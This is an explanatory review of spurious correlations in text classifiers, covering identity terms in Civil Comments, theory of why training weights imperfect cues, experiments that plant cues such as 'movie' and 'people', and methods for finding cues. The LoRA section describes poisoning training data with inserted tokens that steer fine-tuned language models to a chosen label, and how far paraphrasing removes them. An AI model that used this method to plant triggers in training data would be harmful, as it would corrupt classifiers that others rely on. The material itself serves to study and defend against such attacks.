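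Joshi and colleagues show that it is hard to test whether a model relies too much on a word or pattern that matters in context. In their example, high word overlap between two sentences often, but not always, means that the first implies the second. On high-overlap pairs where the first sentence does not imply the second, RoBERTa-large got 56.2 percent right in one test set and 93.6 percent in another. The harder set also contains unusual grammar, so the model's low score there may reflect trouble with the grammar as much as reliance on overlap.

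They do not discuss identity terms, which seem to belong to either category depending on the comment. In "My Muslim neighbour runs the bakery", the word "Muslim" is irrelevant to toxicity, and any other adjective would leave the comment harmless. In "Muslims should not be allowed to vote", the identity is necessary to the attack, because replacing "Muslims" with "toddlers" makes the comment harmless. Replacing it with "Christians", however, leaves the comment toxic. A toxicity classifier therefore needs to recognise that a comment is about a group of people, but *which* group it is should usually make little difference. Exceptions include slurs and stereotypes that only work against one group.

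In at least half of the toxic comments with identity mentions in CivilComments-WILDS, most raters saw no identity attack, so the mention is probably closer to an irrelevant word like "Titanic" than to a word that affects meaning, like "not". Deleting all identity information from a classifier would make it ignore the irrelevant mentions, but could also stop it from recognising many attacks. Similarly, when Joshi and colleagues removed word overlap from a model's internal representation, accuracy dropped sharply on the pairs where overlap was misleading. Removing an irrelevant punctuation cue did little harm.

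### Why standard training gives weight to an imperfect cue

A small logistic regression shows how a cue gets weight even when genuine words are enough. Give each review two features. The genuine feature g is +1 if the review contains praise and −1 if it contains blame, and it always matches the label y, which is also +1 or −1. The cue c matches the label in 90 percent of reviews. The model computes a score

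s = w_g g + w_c c

and turns it into a probability of a positive label, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The loss on a review is log(1 + e^(−ys)).

Training starts with both weights at zero, so the model gives every review a probability of 0.5. Each weight then moves in proportion to how well its feature matches the labels. After one step of size 1, averaged over the reviews, w_g is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and w_c is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4. The cue gets nearly as much weight as the genuine word because both reduce the error when the model can't yet tell positive reviews from negative ones.

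With more training, w_g keeps growing, since a larger value always lowers the loss. The cue's weight settles near ½ ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 1.1, where the benefit in the 90 percent of reviews balances the harm in the other 10 percent. By then the genuine word, when present, outweighs the cue. But if a review's only negative word is "lackluster", which did not appear in the training data, g is effectively zero, and the model assigns a probability of 75 percent to the label that goes with the cue.

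Words that express sentiment or toxicity are not perfect predictors either, because of sarcasm, mixed reviews and wrong labels. A spurious cue can therefore improve predictions on data like the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that in linear regression, relying less on such a cue can raise the test loss when the test data resemble the training data. Identity mentions in Civil Comments are a plausible example.

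### Memorising the exceptions

The two-feature model is too simple to explain why a classifier follows a cue even when clear genuine words contradict it, because it can fit the 10 percent of exceptions only by giving more weight to the genuine word. A model with many features can instead memorise the exceptions, for example by associating the positive label with a rare surname that occurs in only one of them.

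Memorising can also require smaller weights. The *margin* of a review is its score multiplied by its label, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. When a linear model can classify all its training data correctly, long training on the logistic loss moves it towards the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every review a margin of at least 1.

Suppose the genuine feature is still +1 or −1, but the cue is stronger, with values of +10 or −10, and is wrong in only 5 training reviews. Each review also has 1,000 irrelevant details with random values of +1 or −1. A model that uses only the genuine feature needs a weight of 1 to give every review a margin of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. A model that uses the cue needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the sum, but the 5 exceptions then have margins of −1. Putting a weight of size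 0.002 on each of an exception's 1,000 details raises its margin by 2 and adds only 1,000 × 0.002² = 0.004 to the sum. With all five exceptions corrected, the sum is about 0.03, ignoring small overlaps between the details of different reviews. This model classifies every training review correctly, but when the cue is wrong in a new review, the memorised details don't help and the cue determines the prediction.

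Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied this effect in *overparameterised* models, which are large enough to fit every training example. In their theory the genuine feature is noisy, so a model that relies on it must memorise some examples from every group, whereas a model that relies on a cleaner cue must memorise only the examples that contradict the cue. They also trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where gender was the cue. The smallest network misclassified 25.6 percent of its worst group, while the largest networks misclassified more than 60 percent of theirs, even though their average error was lower.

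These networks used a loss that gave each group equal weight. Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size without this weighting, so using a smaller model does not fix the problem under standard training. Their proof also assumes that the cue fails in at most about 1 in 2,000 training examples. Their simulations show the same pattern when the cue fails in as many as 1 in 10, but none of their experiments uses text.

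Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a model can rely on a spurious cue even when it isn't overparameterised and the genuine feature has no noise. They trained a linear model with 300 features on 1,000 artificial examples. One feature determined the label perfectly, another was a cue ten times as large that matched the label 90 percent of the time, and the rest were noise. The model got every training example right. On test data where the cue matched the label only 10 percent of the time, its accuracy was below 40 percent, although the perfect feature alone would have given 100 percent. It got about 90 percent of test examples right when the cue matched the label and about 30 percent when it didn't.

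Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the max-margin solution, which allows some examples to have much larger margins than others. They propose losses that push all margins towards the same value. On CivilComments-WILDS, worst-group accuracy was 60.1 percent with standard training and 67.8 to 69.9 percent with these losses. The gain fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, partly because they also tuned the new losses separately for toxic and non-toxic comments, which could by itself improve accuracy on such unbalanced data.

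The theory describes identity mentions less well than some other cues. In all these models the cue points to the right label in a large majority of examples, as "movie" would if someone had deleted most of the positive reviews that contain it. But most comments that mention an identity are not toxic. A classifier that treated every mention as toxic would misclassify far more of these comments than it got right, and would have to memorise the exceptions. An identity mention is more likely to change the prediction in comments where the other evidence is weak, as the cue did with "lackluster".

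How common a link is in the data only partly determines its effect. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) also considers how easily a model can learn the cue and how hard the intended task is. It combines all three factors in a score that compares how well two models fit the worst group, one with standard training and one with extra weight on small groups. The score is above zero when the second model fits that group better. Civil Comments scores 1.00, compared with 2.39 for the celebrity photographs and −0.15 for a dataset of sentence pairs. Part of the Civil Comments score may come from the shortage of toxic comments rather than from identity, because weighting small groups more heavily also gives toxic comments more weight.

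## Experiments that plant a false cue in the training data

A researcher who suspects that a classifier relies on "movie" can create the correlation on purpose. The researcher chooses a word that has no bearing on the label, arranges the training data so that the word predicts the label, and then tests the model on texts where the word doesn't predict the label. Training a second model on data without the planted correlation shows how many of the mistakes would have happened anyway.

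### "Book", "movie" and "people"

Chew and colleagues planted three words by deleting texts. From Amazon binary they removed every negative review that contained "book" and every positive review that contained "movie". (Reviews that contained both words had to go too, since they can't satisfy both rules.) From Civil Comments they removed every non-toxic comment that contained "people". The remaining training data satisfy

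p(positive | "book") = 1

p(negative | "movie") = 1

p(toxic | "people") = 1

The experiment uses "book" and "movie" because both words are frequent and a pretrained model represents them as similar. It leaves the texts and labels unchanged, so every remaining "movie" review really is negative.

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the filtered data and averaged the results of three runs with different random seeds. For comparison, they trained what they call the ideal model on an unfiltered random sample of the same size.

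Each model gets two scores. *Biased accuracy* is its accuracy on test texts filtered by the same rules as the training data. *Robust accuracy* is its accuracy on unfiltered test texts that contain at least one of the planted words. With standard fine-tuning, biased accuracy was 95.7 percent on Amazon and 86.5 percent on Civil Comments, while robust accuracy was 53.3 and 50.3 percent.

These two scores come from different kinds of text, because the first test set also includes texts with none of the planted words. Comments that contain "people" might be harder to classify, since the ideal model's score also falls on them, from 85.2 to 82.2 percent. That could explain about 3 points of the 36-point drop on the comments. On Amazon, the ideal model's score rises from 94.8 to 95.6 percent, so harder texts wouldn't explain any of the 42-point drop.

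### Why the accuracy is close to 50 percent

Suppose a test set has 100 comments containing the word "people", 50 of them toxic, and the model calls all 100 toxic. Its accuracy is 50 percent because the labels are evenly split. Chew and colleagues describe this level of accuracy as random guessing, but a model that follows the cue gives the same answer every time.

The Amazon figure works the same way, but with two words that point in opposite directions. If half of the "book" reviews are positive and half of the "movie" reviews are negative, a model that looks only at these words gets half of them right. The extra 3.3 points could arise because book reviews lean positive or movie reviews lean negative in the unfiltered data, or because strong words of praise or blame sometimes outweighed the cue. If the second explanation accounted for all 3.3 points, the model would have gone against the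 cue in about 7 percent of the reviews where the cue was wrong. The same calculation for the comments gives less than 1 percent.

The same model would score close to 0 percent on a test set of only harmless comments that contain "people", and close to 100 percent on a test set of only toxic comments that contain it. A robust accuracy of 50 percent is therefore about the lowest possible score on the test used here.

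Most of the training texts presumably contained none of the planted words, so the model could learn from them what praise and abuse look like. But in the texts that did contain them, the cue always predicted the correct label, so standard training never penalised the model for following it.

### What happens to the words inside the model

Chew and colleagues wanted to know how an irrelevant word gains so much influence. They looked at its *nearest neighbours*, the words that the model represents most similarly, before and after fine-tuning. The procedure has three steps:

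1. They give the model a single word, between the markers for the start and end of a text, and average the outputs of its last layer. This gives a list of numbers, or vector, for the word.
2. They do the same for each of the 50,265 tokens in RoBERTa's vocabulary.
3. They rank the tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

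| Planted word | Some neighbours before fine-tuning | Some neighbours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, picture | flawed, disappointing, wasted |
| book | store, library, craft | perfect, remarkable, greatly |
| people | women, players, citizens | stupidity, idiots, coward |

Training changes the nearest neighbours of "movie" in the model's embedding space from words on related topics to words of criticism, as if "movie" meant "disappointing".

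To put a number on the change, Chew and colleagues define a *spurious score*. Let N_i be the word's i-th nearest neighbour in the pretrained model and N′_i its i-th nearest neighbour in the fine-tuned one. A reference model f*, trained on unfiltered data, gives each neighbour a probability of belonging to one of the two labels, for example positive. The score is the average change over the top K = 100 neighbours:

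(1/K) Σ |f*(N_i) − f*(N′_i)|

Suppose there are only two neighbours, "film" and "music", and f* gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.65. If it gives their replacements, "flawed" and "disappointing", 0.05 each, the changes are 0.50 and 0.60. The score is the average change, 0.55, or 55 percentage points. The published scores must be in percentage points, because an average of differences between probabilities can't exceed 1.

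The score for "movie" was 67.4 after training on the filtered data and 0.09 after training on the unfiltered data. The scores for "people" were 28.72 and 2.79. "Film", which Chew and colleagues did not plant, scored 0.03 both times. This is a fairly demanding comparison because deleting the positive "movie" reviews probably also deleted many positive reviews containing "film".

The score depends on how the reference model classifies single words, which are nothing like the reviews it was trained on. If the model gave the 100 original neighbours of "movie" probabilities near 0.5, no replacements could change those probabilities by more than about 50 points on average. A score of 67.4 therefore means that the model gave one label or the other a probability of at least 67 percent, on average, for words like "music" and "online" alone. The formula also compares neighbours by rank, so the score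 rises even if two neighbours with opposite sentiment merely swap places.

The change in neighbours may explain the shortcut, or it may just be another way of observing it. The classifier's final layer works from the language model's output, so it can more easily treat "movie" as evidence of a negative review if that output represents "movie" much like negative words. We would therefore expect some change of this kind in any fine-tuned model that had learned the shortcut.

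### Holding the model close to its pretrained state

If fine-tuning makes "movie" lose its ordinary meaning, limiting how much the language model can change might prevent the shortcut. Chew and colleagues tested four ways to do this, under the name NFL ("doN't Forget your Language"):

- **NFL-F** freezes the language model and trains only the classification head.
- **NFL-CO** adds a penalty to the loss when the model's output for a token moves away from the pretrained model's output for it, measured by cosine distance.
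- **NFL-CP** penalises changes in the model's parameters instead. The penalty is Σ (θ_i − θ_i⁰)², where θ_i⁰ is the pretrained value of the i-th parameter.
- **NFL-PT** freezes the language model but trains a *continuous prompt*, a set of extra vectors that the model processes along with the text, as well as the head.

They compared these with last-layer retraining (DFR), which keeps the fine-tuned language model and refits its head on unfiltered data.

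| Method | Amazon, biased | Amazon, robust | Comments, biased | Comments, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| NFL-F | 89.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| NFL-CO | 92.9 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| NFL-CP | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| NFL-PT | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| DFR, 5% of the unfiltered data | 93.6 | 83.1 | 86.3 | 75.0 |
| DFR, all of the unfiltered data | 93.4 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 78.0 |
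| Ideal model | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

All four methods greatly improve robust accuracy. The best results are within 3 points of the ideal model on Amazon and 1.5 points on Civil Comments, even though the NFL models trained only on the filtered data. NFL-CP seems the best overall choice, since it also loses less than 2 points of biased accuracy on either dataset.

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification* (Chew, 2023), a master's thesis, reports an earlier version of the experiment. On the comments, robust accuracy for standard fine-tuning is the same in both versions, 50.3 percent, but for NFL-CO it is 75.5 percent in the thesis and 73.4 in the later paper. Most other robust accuracies differ by less than a point. A difference of 2 points between methods may therefore mean little, but this variation is far too small to explain the failure of standard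 fine-tuning.

The results only partly support the neighbour explanation. NFL-F can't change any word's neighbours, so its spurious score is zero, yet it has the lowest robust accuracy of the four methods. Its accuracy on Amazon drops 12 points between the two tests. The pretrained model already represents "book" and "movie" differently enough for the head alone to learn part of the shortcut. NFL-CO also has lower spurious scores than NFL-CP for both "movie" (2.28 vs. 4.83) and "people" (1.91 vs. 2.00), but it is less accurate on both robust tests.

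Last-layer retraining gives a rough idea of how much of the damage is in the language model and how much is in the classification head. Refitting the head on all the unfiltered data raises robust accuracy from 53.3 to 88.9 percent on Amazon and from 50.3 to 78.0 percent on Civil Comments, closing about 85 percent of the gap to the ideal model in both cases. The fine-tuned representation must therefore still contain most of what the classifier needs, although its encoding of "movie" on its own now resembles that of a negative word. The remaining gap is consistent with Chew and colleagues' claim that the representation is damaged too.

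The weight of the two penalties is also hard to choose in practice. Chew and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 20,000 and settled on 15,000, which gave a good trade-off between robust and biased accuracy. Someone who has only the biased data can't measure robust accuracy, and choosing by biased accuracy alone would favour no penalty. The frozen model and the continuous prompt don't require this choice, though they have training settings of their own.

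The gap between biased and robust accuracy also depends on the pretrained model. Chew and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with BERT and with DeBERTaV3, a newer model of similar size. With the same restriction, models with better pretrained representations had smaller gaps.

### Which of two matching features a model learns

In the filtered Amazon data, as in the toy set of four reviews, the training labels don't determine whether the model relies on the planted word or on the review's content. Which one it uses seems to depend on the features themselves. Experiments in 2026 on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, were designed to measure this with passages written by another language model. One classifier, for example, was trained to separate Spanish code from English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language.

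In these experiments, the researchers tested 37 features in 663 pairs and gave each feature a *strength*, similar to a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicts how strongly the classifier will favour one feature over the other. For pairs left out of the calculation, the strengths correctly predicted the favoured feature in 92 percent of cases for fine-tuned models. Language and spelling tricks were among the strongest features. Whether a passage contained lies or gave harmful advice was among the weakest, perhaps because detecting this requires understanding the passage.

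None of the passages came from Amazon or Civil Comments, and nobody has rated "movie" against disappointment. But the ratings may explain why a classifier can rely on a single planted word instead of a judgement about the whole text. They also suggest that results for one planted word may not hold for another.

### Planted cues as a test of explanation methods

An *explanation method* gives each word in a text a score for its contribution to the model's prediction. Developers could use these scores to look for shortcuts, but different methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one method ranks "Eastwood" as the most important word, two rank it last and a fourth puts it in the middle. Because nobody planted "Eastwood" as a cue, there is no way to tell which method is right.

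Bastings and colleagues therefore planted cues of their own. They used two sets of film reviews, SST2 and IMDB, and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, which is separate from Civil Comments. They copied texts from each dataset, inserted invented tokens that occur nowhere else, and set each copy's label to match the cue, whatever the text said. These copies made the training data 20 percent larger. The cues came in three kinds:

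- **Single token:** one invented token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label only if a third invented token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two tokens both appear, and the label depends on which comes first.

The last two resemble real cues such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" alone means little.

Before testing the explanations, the researchers checked that the models really used the cues. On texts that all contained a cue, models trained with planted cues were at least 99.7 percent accurate. Models trained on the original data got 50 percent, so the rest of the text did not give the label away. On the ordinary test sets, training with planted cues lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have had almost no sign of a problem.

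They then tested four kinds of method. The *gradient* method measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's vector and scores the word by the gradient's length. *Gradient times input* multiplies the gradient by the word's vector, so a word can count for or against the prediction. *Integrated gradients* averages gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one. *LIME* hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the prediction.

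The table gives their precision on the Wikipedia comments, meaning the share of top-ranked tokens that belong to the planted cue. Precision counts only the top token for a single-token cue and the top two for the others. The LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads text in sequence.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
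| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients (best setting) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LIME (3,000 altered copies) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The method that works best for BERT works worst for the LSTM. Gradient times input finds the single-token cue every time in the LSTM but less than half the time in BERT. Even a small change, such as averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length, lowers BERT's precision on this cue from 0.99 to about 0.4.

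The length of the gradient looks like the best of these methods for inspecting a BERT-based toxicity classifier. However, each figure comes from a single trained model. An invented token that determines the label should also be easier to find than a word like "people", which has ordinary uses too. Finding the invented token therefore doesn't show that a method will find real shortcuts, though a method that misses it is probably a poor choice for that task.

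### A few inserted tokens in large models

Developers often adapt large language models with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. For a d × d weight matrix, the correction is the product of a d × r matrix and an r × d matrix, where r is the *rank*. With d = 1,000 and r = 1, LoRA trains 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, tested whether inserted tokens can control models adapted with LoRA. They inserted dates, country names or web-page code into training texts that had one particular label. They used IMDB, Bias in Bios (short biographies), a set of financial texts and a set of common-sense questions. The models ranged from 22 million to 24 billion parameters.

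The simplest experiment added one date to every training text with a given label and to all 25,000 test texts. When the date was paired with label 0, the model gave that label to 24,686 of the test texts, or 98.7 percent. When it was paired with label 1, the model gave label 1 to 98.0 percent of them. If the test set is evenly split between the two labels, as IMDB's is, these models can't have been more than about 52 percent accurate, which is close to the result for "people".

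This result seems to be evidence against the idea that staying close to the pretrained model prevents shortcuts, since LoRA also leaves the original weights unchanged, but the planted cue was stronger here than in the Amazon experiment. Every text with one label contained a date, so the model could classify the whole training set by checking for a date. In the Amazon experiment, Chew and colleagues' models still had to learn about sentiment from the reviews without "book" or "movie".

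The effect of rank depended on how many tokens Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted. When they inserted one token into half of the texts with the chosen label, models with a higher rank relied on it more. When they inserted tokens equal to 10 percent of each affected text, models with a higher rank usually relied on them less. For the smallest model on IMDB, the difference between accuracy with the cue and accuracy on clean text fell from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 points at rank 64.

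That difference is an imperfect measure of reliance, because the tokens in this test appear only with the label they predict. A model that already classifies 95 percent of clean reviews correctly can gain at most 5 points from them, however heavily it relies on them. This may be why the difference is less than 1 point for Llama-3-8B (8 billion parameters). The difference for Mistral Small (24 billion) was 12.3 points, so its accuracy on clean reviews was at most 87.7 percent. Bastings and colleagues' much smaller BERT reached 93.5 percent on IMDB, so Mistral Small was probably making poor use of the text.

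Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that LoRA makes models prone to following planted words, but their main experiments compare LoRA models with each other. RoBERTa followed planted words just as closely after ordinary fine-tuning, so the weakness isn't unique to LoRA.

They also tried to remove the planted tokens, one of which was the word "Amazon", by having language models paraphrase the texts. This lowered the share of successful manipulations from 50.1 to 18.8 percent. Paraphrasing removed stray web-page code but often kept names and numbers, which can pass for part of the content. In the settings where the tokens usually survived, 62 to 85 percent of manipulations succeeded.

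### Weaker correlations

A cue that is never wrong is unusual in real data, since some reviews containing a common word such as "movie" are bound to be positive. Chew and colleagues also trained models on data in which the planted link held in 80 or 90 percent of cases, but they report no accuracies for these models, only two-dimensional plots of the word representations. In the plots, "book" still moves towards positive words and "movie" towards negative ones, and the effect is clearer at 90 percent than at 80. The plots were made with t-SNE, which is good at showing which points are close together but doesn't preserve distances well. They can't show how many extra mistakes these models would make.

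The small logistic model from the theory above suggests that raising a cue's accuracy from 90 to 100 percent matters a great deal. When the model also has a perfect genuine feature, the cue's weight settles at about 0.7 if the cue is right 80 percent of the time and about 1.1 if it is right 90 percent of the time. At 100 percent the weight has no limit, because a larger weight always lowers the training loss. If a new review contains no genuine word that the model knows, the cue alone gives its label a probability of 67 percent at 80 percent accuracy, 75 percent at 90, and nearly 100 percent at 100. A real language model is far more complicated, but its training also stops penalizing reliance on the cue once the last counterexample is gone.

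Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) report accuracy results for imperfect cues in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They used Amazon book reviews labelled as helpful or unhelpful, news articles sorted by topic, and film plots sorted by genre. In one version, they inserted tokens that matched the label 70 percent of the time in half of the training data and 90 percent of the time in the other half. At test time they reversed the link completely, so a model that followed only the cue would get every text wrong.

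The experiments compared standard training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that penalises a model if its best classifier differs between the two halves of the training data. IRM was more accurate on the reversed test in all nine combinations of dataset and type of cue, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. Where the gap was largest, standard training was at most 41.9 percent accurate, so an imperfect cue can evidently make a classifier much less accurate.

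But Grunenwald and colleagues also made the text less reliable as evidence by changing 20 percent of the labels at random before they inserted the tokens. They expected the real content of the texts to outweigh the tokens otherwise. After this change, neither the text nor the cue could predict the label much more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers also froze the language model and trained only a linear layer on top of it. With clean labels and full fine-tuning, a cue of the same strength might matter much less.

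A full reversal is only one way a link can change. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, give the example of a model that learns to treat Amazon as a sign of positive sentiment and then fails when most Amazon reviews in the test data are negative. Testing at several strengths of the link would show more than a single test. If a cue matched the label in 70, 50 and then 30 percent of test reviews, the accuracy of a model that followed only the cue would match those percentages, while the accuracy of a model that ignored the cue would stay the same. A model that relied partly on the cue would lose accuracy, but less than one that followed only the cue.

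In the experiments on feature strength, adding counterexamples made models rely more on the intended feature, and the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the training data. If 5,000 reviews in a sample contain "movie" and 99 percent of them have the same label, the other 50 are counterexamples. If 200,000 reviews in the full Amazon set contain the word, the same percentage leaves 2,000. A cue that misleads a model trained on the sample might therefore do little harm with the full set, even though the percentage is the same.

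How researchers plant the cue also affects what they can conclude. Deleting positive reviews that contain "movie" also removes many positive uses of "actor" and "plot", so the model may learn to associate the whole subject of film with negative sentiment. Inserting an invented token avoids this problem but makes the text less natural.

Chew and colleagues balanced the Civil Comments labels before planting "people". In the balanced test set, a model that follows the planted cue gets about half of the comments with "people" right. In the original data, the same model would get only about 8 percent of such comments right, if they are toxic about as often as the rest. The balanced test therefore understates how badly this model would do on a real news site.

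Balancing also strengthens natural cues, as the counts of identity mentions showed. Among comments that mention gay people, it raises the toxic share from 28.4 percent to about 82 percent. A planted link of 80 percent is therefore realistic for a model trained on balanced comments, but not for one trained on the original mix.

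## Searches for false cues that nobody planted

The experiments with planted words show that a classifier can learn to treat "movie" as criticism when every counterexample is removed, but not whether classifiers trained on unaltered data rely on such words, or on which ones. To identify a false cue that nobody planted, a researcher has to show that a word correlates with a label in the data, that the word is irrelevant to that label, and that the model's predictions depend on it. Most search methods establish only one or two of these.

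### Reviews reduced to stop words

In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) looked at *stop words*, very common words such as "the", "of" and "and". They kept only the stop words in each text and shuffled them. "The movie was not as good as the book" would become something like "as not the was the as", from which few readers could guess the reviewer's opinion.

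BERT did better than one might expect after fine-tuning on these remains. It classified 77.3 percent of Yelp reviews and 68.7 percent of IMDB film reviews correctly, where guessing would get 50 percent. (With the full text it got 97.6 and 94.2 percent.) Even simple counting worked. Let P(w) be the share of stop words in positive training reviews that are the word w, and Q(w) the same share in negative ones. A review gets the score

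Σ log(P(w) / Q(w))

summed over its stop words, and counts as positive if the score is above zero. This rule was right for 70.4 percent of Yelp reviews and 64.3 percent of IMDB reviews. Each word is weak evidence, but a long review contains a great many of them.

Not all of this signal is spurious, because the usual list of stop words includes "not" (Daly, 2017), and negation affects sentiment. Shuffling also leaves the number of stop words unchanged, so BERT could have used the review's length.

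These scores describe the data, so Liusie and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary model picks up the same signal. They trained BERT on complete IMDB reviews and tested it on shuffled stop words. It got 57.7 percent right, and a network of the same design without pretraining got 60.0 percent. They also ranked tweets by the IMDB stop-word score and checked how often each model predicted "positive" at different points in the ranking. The predictions of the network without pretraining followed the score closely, while BERT's followed it only mildly. Stop words therefore probably have little influence on a pretrained classifier that can see the whole review, at least for film reviews. The experiments did not include Amazon or Civil Comments.

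### Which strong words are spurious?

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, first trained a logistic regression on word counts. This model gives each word a single weight, which makes its reliance on that word easy to read. They listed the words with the largest weights, and two annotators marked a sample of these as spurious or genuine, agreeing on 96 percent of them.

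One of the datasets consisted of sentences from reviews in Amazon's Kindle store. The annotators marked 219 words there and judged 119 of them spurious, including "boy" and "girl". For toxic comments, they judged 40 of 113 words spurious. Wang and Culotta say the comments come from Wikipedia, but they link to Jigsaw's 2019 contest, so the text is probably Civil Comments.

They wanted a program to make these judgements for new words. Their method borrows from *matching*, which medical researchers use when they can't run an experiment: compare each treated patient with a similar untreated one. Here the "treatment" is a word. For each sentence s that contains the word, the program finds the most similar context s* without it and subtracts the labels, which are +1 or −1. The average difference over N sentences is the word's estimated *treatment effect*:

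τ = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

"It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive review, and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative one. Their labels differ by 2, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. "Smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matches "it works under the direction of kevin". Both are positive, so the difference is 0.

The estimate fails when the matches are bad. Suppose a word occurs only in positive sentences and the program matches each of them with a random sentence from a balanced dataset. Half of the label differences will be 2 and half 0, so the word gets an estimated effect of 1 even if it conveys no sentiment. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier that also uses the closeness of the matches as an input. It separated spurious from genuine words with an AUC of 0.66 on Kindle reviews and 0.82 on toxic comments. This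 is good enough to shorten the list of words a person has to check, but the person is still needed.

Removing the words that this program rated most likely to be spurious affected the logistic regression as expected. AUC rose by up to 30 percent on Kindle sentences where the cue pointed to the wrong label and fell by about 20 percent on those where it pointed to the right one. Performance on the two groups combined declined gradually because the second group was larger.

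A model that counts words has to give "boy" the same weight in every sentence, but BERT can use the surrounding words and may give it no weight when the opinion is clear. The Kindle result therefore shows that Amazon text contains natural spurious cues and that a simple model uses them, but it can't show that a fine-tuned language model does.

### Words that change their neighbours

Chew and colleagues' spurious score measures how far a word's nearest neighbours change in sentiment or toxicity during fine-tuning. They applied it to data without planted cues, starting with words that other researchers already suspected. Before fine-tuning on Civil Comments, the neighbours of "gay" included "beard", "dog" and "wood". Afterwards they included "lesbians", "foreigner", "upsetting" and several obscenities. The neighbours of "black" changed from mostly colours to a mixture of insults and names of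 other groups.

The researchers then ranked RoBERTa's whole vocabulary by the score and asked three people whether each top-ranked word was "causally related to the labels". A word counted as spurious if at least two of them thought it was not.

| Dataset | Spurious among top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon binary | 50% | 40% | 40% | liberal, flashy, passive, average, empty |
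| Civil Comments | 50% | 45% | 43% | Canada, witches, pitches, monkeys, animals |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 60% | 50% | 53% | void, sleeps, taste, bottom |

These percentages are hard to interpret as a success rate. Most words have nothing to do with sentiment, so a list of randomly chosen words would probably score above 50 percent on the annotators' question. "Liberal" is interesting because of its high score, but nobody checked whether changing it in a review changes the prediction.

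Some of the judgements are also debatable. "Average" and "flashy" often express an opinion of a product, and "monkeys" and "animals" can be insults. "Witches" and "pitches" may have scored high because they are spelled like a common insult. Chew and colleagues give the model each word on its own, without a sentence to show which meaning applies.

"Canada" is the top word for toxicity, and its new neighbours include "hypocrisy", "ridiculous" and "idiots". According to the published figures, it appears with the same label, presumably the toxic one, in 94 percent of cases in the balanced data. If so, about 58 percent of comments with "Canada" were toxic before the data was balanced, twice the rate for comments that mention gay people. That seems far too high for the name of a country. The figure may come from a small number of comments, or from a token that covers only some uses of the word.

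Neither "gay" nor "black" is among the eight top words published for Civil Comments, possibly because the score depends on how a reference model rates a word's neighbours. For planted cues, the reference model was trained on unfiltered data, but here Chew and colleagues had to use the same fine-tuned model that they were inspecting. If fine-tuning moved a whole family of related words towards toxicity, that model would rate the old and new neighbours alike and the score would stay low.

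### Comparing datasets and swapping synonyms

The word "Spielberg" may help to classify film reviews but not restaurant reviews, whereas "great" helps with both. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) uses this difference to look for spurious words without human labels. To measure a word's importance, Wang, Yang and colleagues take its *attention score*, which is the weight BERT gives the word when it combines a text into a single summary, and multiply it by the probability of the predicted label. They then run the same classifier on two datasets and look for words that are important in only one.

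For Amazon reviews of kitchen products, the most important words included "Definitely" and "Recommend", but also "utensils", "thermometer", "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". The comparison can't distinguish these product words from genuine sentiment words that are used mainly for one subject. "Delicious" matters in restaurant reviews but hardly occurs in film reviews, so it looks as suspicious as "Spielberg".

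Wang and colleagues therefore also test the predictions by replacing each suspect word with words of similar meaning and measuring how much the accuracy changes. Some replacements changed the prediction even though they didn't alter the customer's opinion of the product. In a complaint about a container that let food go mouldy, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction from negative to positive. In a lukewarm review of a remote control, changing "iPhone" to "ipod" turned it from positive to negative.

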